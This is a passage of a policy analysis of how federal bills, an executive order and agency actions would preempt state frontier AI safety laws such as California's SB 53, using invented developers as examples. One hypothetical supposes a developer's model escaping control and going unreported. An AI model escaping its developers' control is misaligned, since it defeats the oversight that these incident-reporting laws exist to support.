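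The Senate was using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority, but every provision has to affect federal spending or revenue, which a ban on state laws doesn't do by itself. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to broadband grants. A state that took a share of $500 million in new funding would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. In principle California could have refused the money and kept its laws, so the Senate version was weaker than an outright ban.

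Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz, then withdrew her support and led the amendment to remove it. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, with Cruz voting in favor. The margin overstates opposition to preemption, because by then senators knew the moratorium was lost and had little reason to defend it. The vote is better evidence that senators opposed a long moratorium without accompanying federal rules.

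Supporters tried again later that year with the annual defense bill. Congress passes it every year, so members often accept a clause they dislike to get the rest. This attempt also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

### Separate bills

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, proposed a moratorium in a standalone bill, H.R. 5388. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes it as a temporary moratorium on certain state laws that restrict AI models and systems in interstate commerce. The bill would also require a federal plan for maintaining American leadership in AI. The plan might guide agencies, but it wouldn't require Alder, the largest of the invented developers, to disclose anything. On 16 June 2026 the bill was still listed as introduced.

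Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations, but it would leave SB 53 in force.

Blackburn released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on 18 March 2026, two days before the White House published its recommendations. The law firm Alston & Bird found that her draft generally shares the White House's priorities but differs on copyright and developers' liability. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post.

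Liability can partly substitute for a safety rule, because a company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. Officials wouldn't get a developer's safety plan from it, or an early warning that someone had stolen a model's weights.

### Why Trump signed an order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In it, he wrote that the country is in a race with adversaries and that its AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He complained that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and objected to states regulating beyond their borders.

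Trump also complained that states increasingly make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. His example was Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the compliance burden as inconsistent and costly.

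Some of these complaints have little to do with frontier safety laws. SB 53 exempts start-ups from its heaviest duties and doesn't require developers to change their models' answers. The complaint that states regulate beyond their borders applies better, since a California rule on how Alder tests a model affects a product that Alder sells in every state.

### What an order can and can't do

An executive order can't preempt a state statute. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal laws and treaties priority over state law, and an executive order is none of these. It is mainly an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to do more, and Congress has not authorized him to cancel state AI laws. A federal agency's regulation can override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

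According to Broadband Breakfast, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote four days after Trump signed the order that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and Alder would still have had to comply with it in full.

The order instead gives federal agencies a series of tasks, most of them meant to put pressure on states:

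1. Within 30 days, the attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
2. Within 90 days, by 11 March 2026, the Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws and picks out laws for the task force to challenge.
3. By the same date, Commerce makes states with laws on the list ineligible for certain broadband money. Other agencies consider similar conditions for their own grants.
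4. Also by 11 March, the FTC explains when federal consumer law preempts state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs".
5. Within 90 days of the list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) begins deciding whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
6. White House advisers draft a law for Congress that preempts state AI laws in conflict with the president's policy. They may not propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, most AI infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

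The FCC step is the only one that could lead an agency to require disclosure from model developers. It depends on the Commerce list, so a late list delays it. A developer or a state could also argue that Congress gave the FCC power over communications networks, not over how companies build AI models.

### Suing the states

The order lets the task force argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is unlawful for some other reason. LawAI reads the last category as covering any legal theory the Justice Department can come up with.

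The commerce argument relies on a rule that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate trade. Under this rule, a state may not pass laws that favor its own businesses or burden interstate trade far more than their benefits justify. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 should be at least as easy to defend, because it treats developers from every state alike and several of the largest are based in California.

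Existing federal regulations don't help the task force much either. Few of them deal with frontier models, so a state safety law has little to conflict with.

Free speech challenges are a more serious risk for the states. The order requires the Commerce list to include laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts, but they are much stricter when a law makes a company give its views on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

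Alder could argue that a frontier AI framework forces it to take a position on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, a question on which experts disagree. California could answer that it only requires Alder to describe its own procedures. The state has the better argument on most of SB 53's ten topics, but a judge might consider them separately and strike down one or two. The task force appears not to have brought such a case as of early December 2026.

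### Withholding broadband money

The funding condition applies to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to expand high-speed internet. About $21 billion was left after states finished their construction plans. States hope to spend much of it on "non-deployment" activities such as workforce training and telehealth, and they could lose this money.

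If a state stood to receive $200 million and its AI law appeared on the list, it could repeal the law, give up the money or sue. In court it would argue that agencies can attach only the conditions that Congress has authorized, and that Congress created this program to connect homes to the internet. The order partly addresses this argument by requiring Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, which would give government lawyers a link between the condition and the program. It also limits the condition to what federal law allows.

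Agencies can also consider asking a state with a disfavored law to sign an agreement not to enforce it while receiving a grant. Under a three-year grant, the agreement would amount to a three-year moratorium on enforcement.

This pressure would work best on small rural states. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that New Hampshire has nearly $200 million left for non-deployment activities. That is about $140 per resident. California, New York and Illinois have much larger budgets and have already passed frontier AI laws. The condition is therefore more likely to discourage other states from legislating than to undo the existing laws.

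No state had lost money over its AI laws by the end of September 2026, because the administration still hadn't issued rules for the BEAD broadband program's non-deployment funds. States with no AI law were waiting too, and a bipartisan group of senators complained about the delay. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported that the eventual rules would have to identify which states lose funding over AI laws.

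### The missed deadlines

According to S&P Global, the Justice Department set up the task force in a memo dated 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the Commerce list, the broadband conditions and the FTC statement were all more than a month late on 24 April. A White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months. The FTC released its proposal in July, but the Commerce list does not appear to have come out by early December.

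The delayed list is supposed to identify which laws put states' money at risk. Without it, a governor deciding whether to sign a frontier safety bill has to guess whether the bill would do so. That uncertainty may discourage some states, but Illinois still enacted SB 315 in July.

Representative Don Beyer and Senator Brian Schatz, both Democrats, introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order, according to Steptoe. Trump could veto the repeal even after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

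### The fight over Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, regulated AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending, college admissions and hiring. Companies had to disclose information about these systems and take steps to prevent discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court on 9 April 2026. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

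The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to guard against unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, but it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said that laws forcing models to give false results or promote ideological bias "threaten national and economic security".

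No judge ruled on whether that was right. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might change the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties and investigations over alleged violations. The protection was to last until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed many of the original law's safety and testing requirements.

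The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning in court. How much the lawsuit contributed is unclear, because Colorado had already postponed the law once and its legislators were debating changes before xAI sued. The case also offers little evidence of how a challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 would fare. None of them regulates discrimination, so the Justice Department would need a different constitutional argument against them.

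### The FTC's theory

The FTC's proposed policy statement applies an old ban on deceptive business practices to AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission would pursue companies that secretly steer a model toward goals its users didn't ask for and wouldn't expect. The FTC (2026) argues that if a state law requires a company to distort its model's answers, the company would have to deceive its customers to comply, so the state law is "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with the federal ban.

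Suppose a state required a bank to adjust an AI credit score so that two groups of applicants had similar approval rates. Under the FTC's theory, applicants expect an accurate score, so a bank that adjusted it without telling them would deceive them. If the bank disclosed the adjustment, it could probably obey both the state law and the federal one, and much of the conflict would disappear.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, agreed with EPIC that the FTC can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. It also argued that the FTC's policy statement would violate the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. EFF is right about preemption to the extent that a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law. A court would have to decide whether a particular state law conflicts with the FTC Act.

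PPC Land (2026) reports that the FTC was targeting Colorado's revised law, so scaling back the law in May had not satisfied the administration. But the commission's case should be weaker against a law based on notice, because notice makes deception less likely. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still called the statement a proposal and asked whether this theory or the task force would lead to a court ruling before Congress acts.

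The theory doesn't threaten the frontier safety laws, because Alder can comply with them without changing a single answer from its models.

### What the White House asked Congress for

On 20 March 2026, the administration published the legislative proposal that the order required. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is four pages long and covers seven subjects, from children's safety to copyright. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that it is a non-binding list of recommendations.

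On preemption, the White House asked Congress to replace state laws that impose "undue burdens" with a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would no longer be able to:

- regulate AI development, which the White House calls inherently interstate and tied to foreign policy and national security;
- unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it;
- penalize developers when someone else breaks the law using their models.

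States would keep laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, along with zoning rules and control over their own use of AI. These exceptions wouldn't protect SB 53 from preemption, because it applies only to AI companies and its rules on how developers document their models' risks almost certainly regulate AI development.

Nothing in the framework would replace what California lost. Its closest proposal is that Congress ensure national security agencies have enough expertise to understand frontier models, partly by consulting developers. The framework proposes no rule that would require Alder to discuss a dangerous test result. The White House also asked Congress not to create any "new federal rulemaking body" for AI. This is hard to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act, which relies on a new Under Secretary to write most of its detailed rules.

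The exception for child safety may also have shrunk. The December order exempted lawful state AI laws on child safety from the proposal. The framework's section on children protects generally applicable child protection laws, such as bans on sexual abuse material. A state child safety law written specifically for chatbots fits the order's exception but might not fit the framework's. A later passage preserves "particular laws to protect children" within general law, and Congress would have to decide what that means.

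EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, welcomed the framework's urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

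### Utah's "unfixable" bill

The administration had already shown how it would treat a state frontier safety bill. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former Google sales manager, sponsored HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. The bill resembled SB 53 in most respects.

| Feature | SB 53 | Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
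| Revenue for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million a year | At least $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Published | Published |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days |
| Child protection plan | None | Required for chatbots with 1 million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach |
| Whistleblowers | Certain employees; can sue | Would gain a right to sue |

Utah's HB 286 passed a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Fiefia says he withdrew it.

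By calling the bill unfixable, the White House seemed to object to any state regulation of frontier developers, which is the position it published five weeks later. The burden of complying with different state laws can't fully explain its letter. A large developer that already complied with SB 53 would have had to write a child protection plan and prepare for whistleblower suits, but it could probably have reused much of its safety plan and reporting process. If duplication had been the main problem, the White House could have asked Utah to accept documents that companies file in California.

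The letter had no legal force, but it worked because Utah's Republican leaders had reason to care what a Republican White House thought. The same letter would probably have had no effect in California. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the June primary, with 69.5% of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December, Fiefia said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over matters such as deepfakes and children's safety.

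### Voluntary promises

Trump has also offered voluntary measures. Under his June 2026 order on reviews of AI models, developers can refuse a review without breaking the law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

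The accord's terms go further than SB 53's, which don't require an outside auditor. But if Alder had signed the accord and then dismissed its auditor, it would have faced no penalty under the accord, though Trump could have criticized it in public. Alder could also have left without giving the public a reason, whereas SB 53 requires a company to justify any material change to its published framework.

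State law could make such promises more meaningful. If Alder dismissed its auditor but kept telling the public that an outside firm was checking its catastrophic risk controls, it would violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. If Congress adopted the March framework, federal law would probably preempt that ban along with the rest of SB 53, and California would have to rely on its general consumer protection laws.

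## How the bipartisan House bill would treat state safety laws

Unlike the White House proposals, the bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have worked on since June 2026 would replace some state rules with federal safety duties for developers. Its preemption clause has had three versions. The first barred state rules on AI development for three years. The second permanently bars states from imposing certain duties. The third, which Trahan has published only in outline, would displace only weaker state laws.

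### The June draft

The Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The preemption would have expired three years after enactment, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary on Obernolte's website. It would have left in place laws that apply to everyone, common-law claims such as negligence, and state rules on how people use or deploy AI.

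Development and deployment are hard to separate. If a state banned chatbots that encourage self-harm, the ban would apply to a product in use, but the developer might have to retrain its model to comply. The state and the developer would then disagree over whether the ban regulated deployment or development. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter of 16 June that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

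Trahan's own office read the clause broadly. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the office said the draft would preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office said the draft would affect two other California laws as well: AB 2013, under which developers must publicly describe the data they trained on, and SB 942, on watermarking, which it would preempt only in part. AB 2013 regulates what companies tell the public, so the office apparently counted a duty to describe how a model was built as a rule on development.

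The draft divided people who wanted federal safety rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned a floor into "a federal ceiling", according to ArcaMax. Two software trade groups supported the draft, but the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

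### Splitting the bill

The draft was split into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have held it up. Saxena reports that in July the Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, though the article is inconsistent about whether those were all 11. None had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The frontier safety part became the FRONTIER Act, which the Energy and Commerce Committee must approve. Obernolte told a broadband conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the House could recombine the parts for a floor vote in December. By early December, there was no sign that the hearing had taken place.

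### What section 9 would stop states from doing

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text is narrower than the June clause. It says no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

- disclosure by a developer about catastrophic risk, including its safety plans and test results;
- outside audits and verification of how a developer handles catastrophic risk;
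- reports by a developer to government about safety or security incidents.

The savings clauses preserve state authority over four other matters:

- generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers;
- the use or deployment of AI by deployers and users, as long as the law puts no substantive obligations on developers over how they build, test or release models;
- the protection of minors from harm caused by AI systems;
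- state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

California's training-data law would probably survive, because it isn't about catastrophic risk. The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack would probably survive too, to the extent that it relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

Section 9 would not expressly preempt a state law that made developers build a shutdown switch, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a law requires no disclosure, audit or report. The bill's drafters may not have intended this, and a developer could still argue that the state law conflicted with the federal scheme. California could lose the power to require a published safety plan but keep the power to require a shutdown switch, which companies fought much harder.

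Section 9 is too broad in one respect. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so the first two areas probably cover only laws about frontier models. The third covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who trains or owns an AI model. If a state required companies that make AI models for hospitals to report dangerous dosing errors, section 9 could block the rule. The FRONTIER Act would not replace it, because a dosing model is unlikely to be a frontier model. A court might avoid that result by relying on the paragraph's heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting". Congress could settle the question by adding "frontier" to the text.

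The definition of a developer also weakens the savings clause for deployers. Broadband Breakfast questions whether the protection for privacy and civil rights laws would hold if courts read "developer" broadly. A bank that trains its own lending model is both a developer and a deployer, so it could claim that a state rule on testing for discrimination regulates it as a developer. That claim should fail, because section 9 preempts state law only in the three subject areas, and such a rule falls outside them.

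### What "new" means

The word "new" could save SB 53 or make no difference to it. Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027 with section 9 unchanged. A court could read the word in at least three ways:

- New in time. States keep the duties they already had on 1 March 2027 but can't add any. SB 53 survives.
- New in substance. States can't go beyond what the federal law requires. California could still enforce duties that match the federal ones, but not its broader ban on misleading statements.
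- New because a state law created them. Any duty that exists only because a state passed a frontier law counts. SB 53's disclosure and reporting rules all become unenforceable.

The sponsors seem to have meant something close to the third reading. Their summary, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the clause "is aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) also cites a summary saying the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The standards would not be uniform if those three states kept their own laws.

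But Congress votes on the bill, not the summary, and judges usually start with the bill's text. In ordinary English, a duty that developers have had for 14 months isn't new. Developers could point out that section 9 also bars states from enforcing laws, which suggests that it covers existing ones. That helps them only a little, because a state might also try to enforce a law passed after the federal one took effect.

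California therefore has the better textual argument, but the evidence of what the sponsors wanted favors developers. California couldn't count on a court to resolve that conflict in favor of state law, because the Supreme Court said in 2016 that it does not presume against preemption when a statute has an express preemption clause. Congress could delete "new" if it wants to displace the three laws, or limit section 9 to laws enacted after a stated date if it wants to keep them.

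Illinois would be in a weaker position than California. It enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, but large developers don't have to hire an auditor until 2028. The obligation would not have begun by 1 March 2027, so even a judge who read "new" as referring to time would have to decide whether the requirement dates from its enactment or from 2028.

Even under the reading most favorable to California, the state could keep its current law but not add to it. It could not restore the audits it cut from SB 53 in 2025, or require a report when someone steals a model's weights without hurting anyone. Utah has no frontier AI law to preserve. If it passed a bill like HB 286 after 1 March 2027, section 9 would block the requirements for a safety plan and incident reports, but the savings clause for minors should protect the requirement for a child protection plan.

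### No end date, and a gap at the start

The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would preempt fewer state laws, but it has no end date, so the preemption would last until Congress changed it.

It is also unclear whether the June draft's federal transparency and audit duties would have expired along with its preemption of state law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that they would have, but the sponsors' summary mentions an end date only for the preemption. If both had expired, the state laws would have become enforceable again when the federal duties ended, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it.

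The more urgent problem is that section 9 would apply from the day the bill became law, while many of the federal duties would start later. The table assumes the bill is enacted on 1 March 2027 and a court rules that section 9 covers existing state laws.

| Duty | State rule stops | Federal rule starts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 1 March 2027 | By 1 March 2028 | Up to a year |
| Model report | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | None |
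| Ordinary incident report | 1 March 2027 | By 28 August 2027, when the reporting channel is due | Up to 180 days |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | None |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Never starts; due from 1 January 2028 | By 1 March 2028 | Up to two months |

The model reports would contain less than the table suggests. They have to cover risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but for the first year a developer might have no framework under the federal law and could argue that it had no such assessments to include.

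Suppose Alder, the largest of the invented developers, weakened its safety plan on 1 April 2027. SB 53 would no longer require it to publish a justification. When the federal deadline arrived in 2028, Alder could publish the weaker plan as its first federal framework without having to explain what had changed. If one of its models escaped on 2 April 2027 without threatening anyone's life, Alder might not have to report the escape to any government until the reporting channel opened.

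Section 9 might also end cases about earlier conduct. If California had sued Alder in January 2027 for breaking its framework in 2026, Alder would argue that the state could no longer "enforce" SB 53 at all. No clause in the bill protects pending cases.

Most large developers would probably keep their frameworks online during the gap, since they published them before any law required it. But the gap serves no purpose, and Congress could close it by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins and letting states finish cases over earlier violations.

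### The November rewrite

Because of the midterm elections, Democrats will be able to pass a House bill without Obernolte's support from January, though Senate Republicans or Trump could still block it. Citing Politico, Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not yet signed on to Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act and that she may advance the bill without him.

Beyond preemption, Trahan's changes would broaden the rules on reporting incidents and give developers new disclosure and audit duties over recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new AI models largely without people. Trahan released a section-by-section outline on 19 November. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast.

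Her outline calls for "floor preemption", which would make a state law's strength matter instead of its age. That would settle most of the argument over the word "new". States could also pass stronger laws later, so California could bring back its audits.

The new House may not take up the bill quickly. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against such a committee to protect their own jurisdictions. Trahan's bill would have to go through whichever committees end up with jurisdiction over AI.

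### Who decides which law protects people more

If the final text doesn't assign the decision to anyone, courts will make it. A developer would refuse to comply with a state law, the state would sue, and a judge would have to compare the two laws. Several of the comparisons would be difficult. These examples use the federal duties in the July bill, since the text of the new ones isn't public:

- SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident and often requires an injury first. The federal deadline is 72 hours, with no injury needed for stolen weights or a loss of control. California's rule is clearly weaker and would give way.
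- SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in interviews. The federal ban covers only model reports. California's rule is stronger and would stand.
- SB 53's framework has to cover how a company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The only item on the federal list that mentions internal use is how the company decides whether to allow it. But the federal framework has to meet minimum requirements set by an official, and California's doesn't. Neither is stronger in every way.
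- The Illinois auditor checks more of a developer's conduct than the federal auditor would, but fewer companies need one. The Illinois rule is stronger for Alder. For Birch, which spends heavily on AI but has revenue of only $200 million a year, the federal rule is stronger.

The result also depends on how much of each law the judge compares. If she weighed SB 53 as a whole against the FRONTIER Act, she might find it weaker because it has no audits, and California would lose both its incident rule and its ban on misleading statements. If she compared one duty at a time, California would lose only the incident rule. Comparing duty by duty is much better for the public because the stronger rule applies each time.

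Congress could instead let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decide whether a state law is weaker than the federal one. That would be faster and give every company the same answer. But the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, and the current administration called Utah's fairly modest bill "unfixable". An Under Secretary who shared that view could conclude that every state law is weaker.

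The federal health privacy rule is a useful model because it preserves state laws that are "more stringent" and lists tests for that phrase, such as whether the state law gives patients greater access to their own records. Trahan's bill could likewise list what makes a state AI law more protective, such as a shorter deadline, a wider definition of an incident or a larger group of covered companies. Courts would apply the tests one duty at a time, and the state rule would stay in force until a court ruled against it. Judges would still face hard cases such as the two frameworks, but fewer of them.

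### Three state duties under four clauses

This table shows how the 2025 House moratorium and the three later clauses would affect two duties in SB 53 and one in Illinois's SB 315. Except for the time limits, the entries are legal inferences. The last column assumes that the comparison is made duty by duty and that the rewritten bill keeps the July version's duties.

| State duty | 2025 moratorium | June draft | FRONTIER Act, section 9 | Trahan's outline |
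|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's published framework | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for three years | Unenforceable with no end date, unless "new" spares it | Uncertain; stronger on internal use, weaker on minimum content |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for three years | Same, with a weaker argument from "new" | Probably survives for the companies it covers |
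| SB 53's whistleblower rules | Unclear; they regulate employers more than models | Probably survive | Mostly survive | Survive |

DLA Piper says more cautiously that the June draft "could" preempt the three frontier laws. It seems fairly clear that the draft would have preempted the framework and audit requirements, because both deal largely with how a company assesses a model before release. Preemption of California's model reports would have been less clear, because developers publish them when they release a model, and the draft left states in charge of activities at or after deployment.

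State whistleblower rules are less exposed to preemption under the House bill because they regulate employment. Section 9 covers disclosure "by a developer", but an evaluator who calls the attorney general's hotline speaks for herself, not for the developer. A ban on firing her is also not a requirement to conduct audits or report incidents.

SB 53's anonymous internal channel is at slightly more risk of preemption, because section 9 covers a developer's disclosures to any "other person" about how it manages catastrophic risk. Alder could argue that the monthly updates it must give an employee who uses the channel count as such disclosures. That reading is strained, but a one-line savings clause for employment law would rule it out.

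Section 9 would still weaken the whistleblower rules indirectly. If SB 53's disclosure rules became unenforceable, an employee who reported only that Alder had broken them might not be protected. California's general whistleblower statute would partly make up for this because it also protects reports of federal violations, including breaches of the FRONTIER Act, but Alder would have no federal framework to violate during the gap year.

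### Federal bills without broad preemption

Other members of Congress have proposed duties for AI developers without preempting state law. The strictest proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025, S. 2938). It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy that includes third-party evaluations and attempts to find a model's vulnerabilities. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a developer could not put an advanced system on the market until the system met the program's safety criteria. This is much stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which normally lets a developer release a model once it has published a report.

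A much milder House bill from March 2026, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would require transparency about how companies build, train and deploy foundation models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). Neither it nor S. 2938 is known to contain a broad preemption clause. Without one, SB 53 would remain in force unless a court found that it conflicted with federal law, but a developer can nearly always both pass a federal test and publish a safety plan.

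On 19 November, the same day as Trahan's outline, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models. The bill would also provide for an outside check of developers' work, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". It covers largely the same subjects as July's FRONTIER Act. The main difference is preemption, since Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" that lets states adopt stronger protections.

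Maloy's support matters because Obernolte hasn't accepted a federal floor. She said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", nine months after the White House helped stop Utah from doing so. Her position shows that a floor has some Republican support, though one House Republican can't deliver the Senate votes it would need.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage than the FRONTIER Act. Beyer said the bill's sponsors were still seeking expert advice on its text and working with the committees that would handle it.

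## One national rule or separate state laws: the arguments tested

Nearly everyone in the preemption debate says Congress should set safety rules for frontier developers. They disagree about whether states should have to stop regulating once it does. Supporters of a single national rule make four main arguments:

- conflicting state laws raise companies' costs;
- catastrophic risk crosses state lines;
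- only federal agencies have the necessary expertise and classified information;
- one large state shouldn't make policy for the whole country.

Defenders of state authority answer that states acted when Congress didn't and can revise their laws faster. They add that state laws gave Congress its model, and that a weak federal ceiling could last for decades.

### Do the three state laws conflict?

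The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois don't conflict the way state mudguard rules did in the 1950s, when Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones. A driver going from one state to the other would have had to change mudguards on the way, and the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule in 1959.

| Duty | Main difference | How a large developer can obey all three laws |
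|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Little difference in content | Publish one document |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Report to every state within 72 hours |
| Registration | New York only | Register there |
| Outside audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | Hire one auditor |
| Anonymous reporting channel | California and Illinois | Use one channel in every office |

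CSIS found that state frontier bills agree on the core duties and differ more over which developers and risks they cover. Although OpenAI wants Congress to preempt these laws, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that California, New York and Illinois have aligned on the core elements. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, argues that the fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality" because state laws increasingly work as a national standard.

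The costs of these duties still add up. Suppose Alder, the invented company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, spends $5 million a year on the Illinois audit, New York's registration and lawyers who keep its filings consistent. Alder takes in that much in a little over two hours. A tenth of that, $500,000, would be 5% of yearly revenue for Cedar, the startup that takes in $10 million, though Cedar is too small to need the audit.

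Real conflicts could also arise later. If one state made developers publish their full nerve agent tests and another banned publication as dangerous, Alder couldn't obey both. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, gave a similar example at the December panel that Keith covered. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. That complaint is fair but unrelated to frontier safety.

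Most of the alarm about a patchwork of state laws concerns AI laws that don't deal with frontier safety. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The 131 include none of the three state frontier safety laws, because the underlying data end on 10 July 2025, before any governor had signed one.

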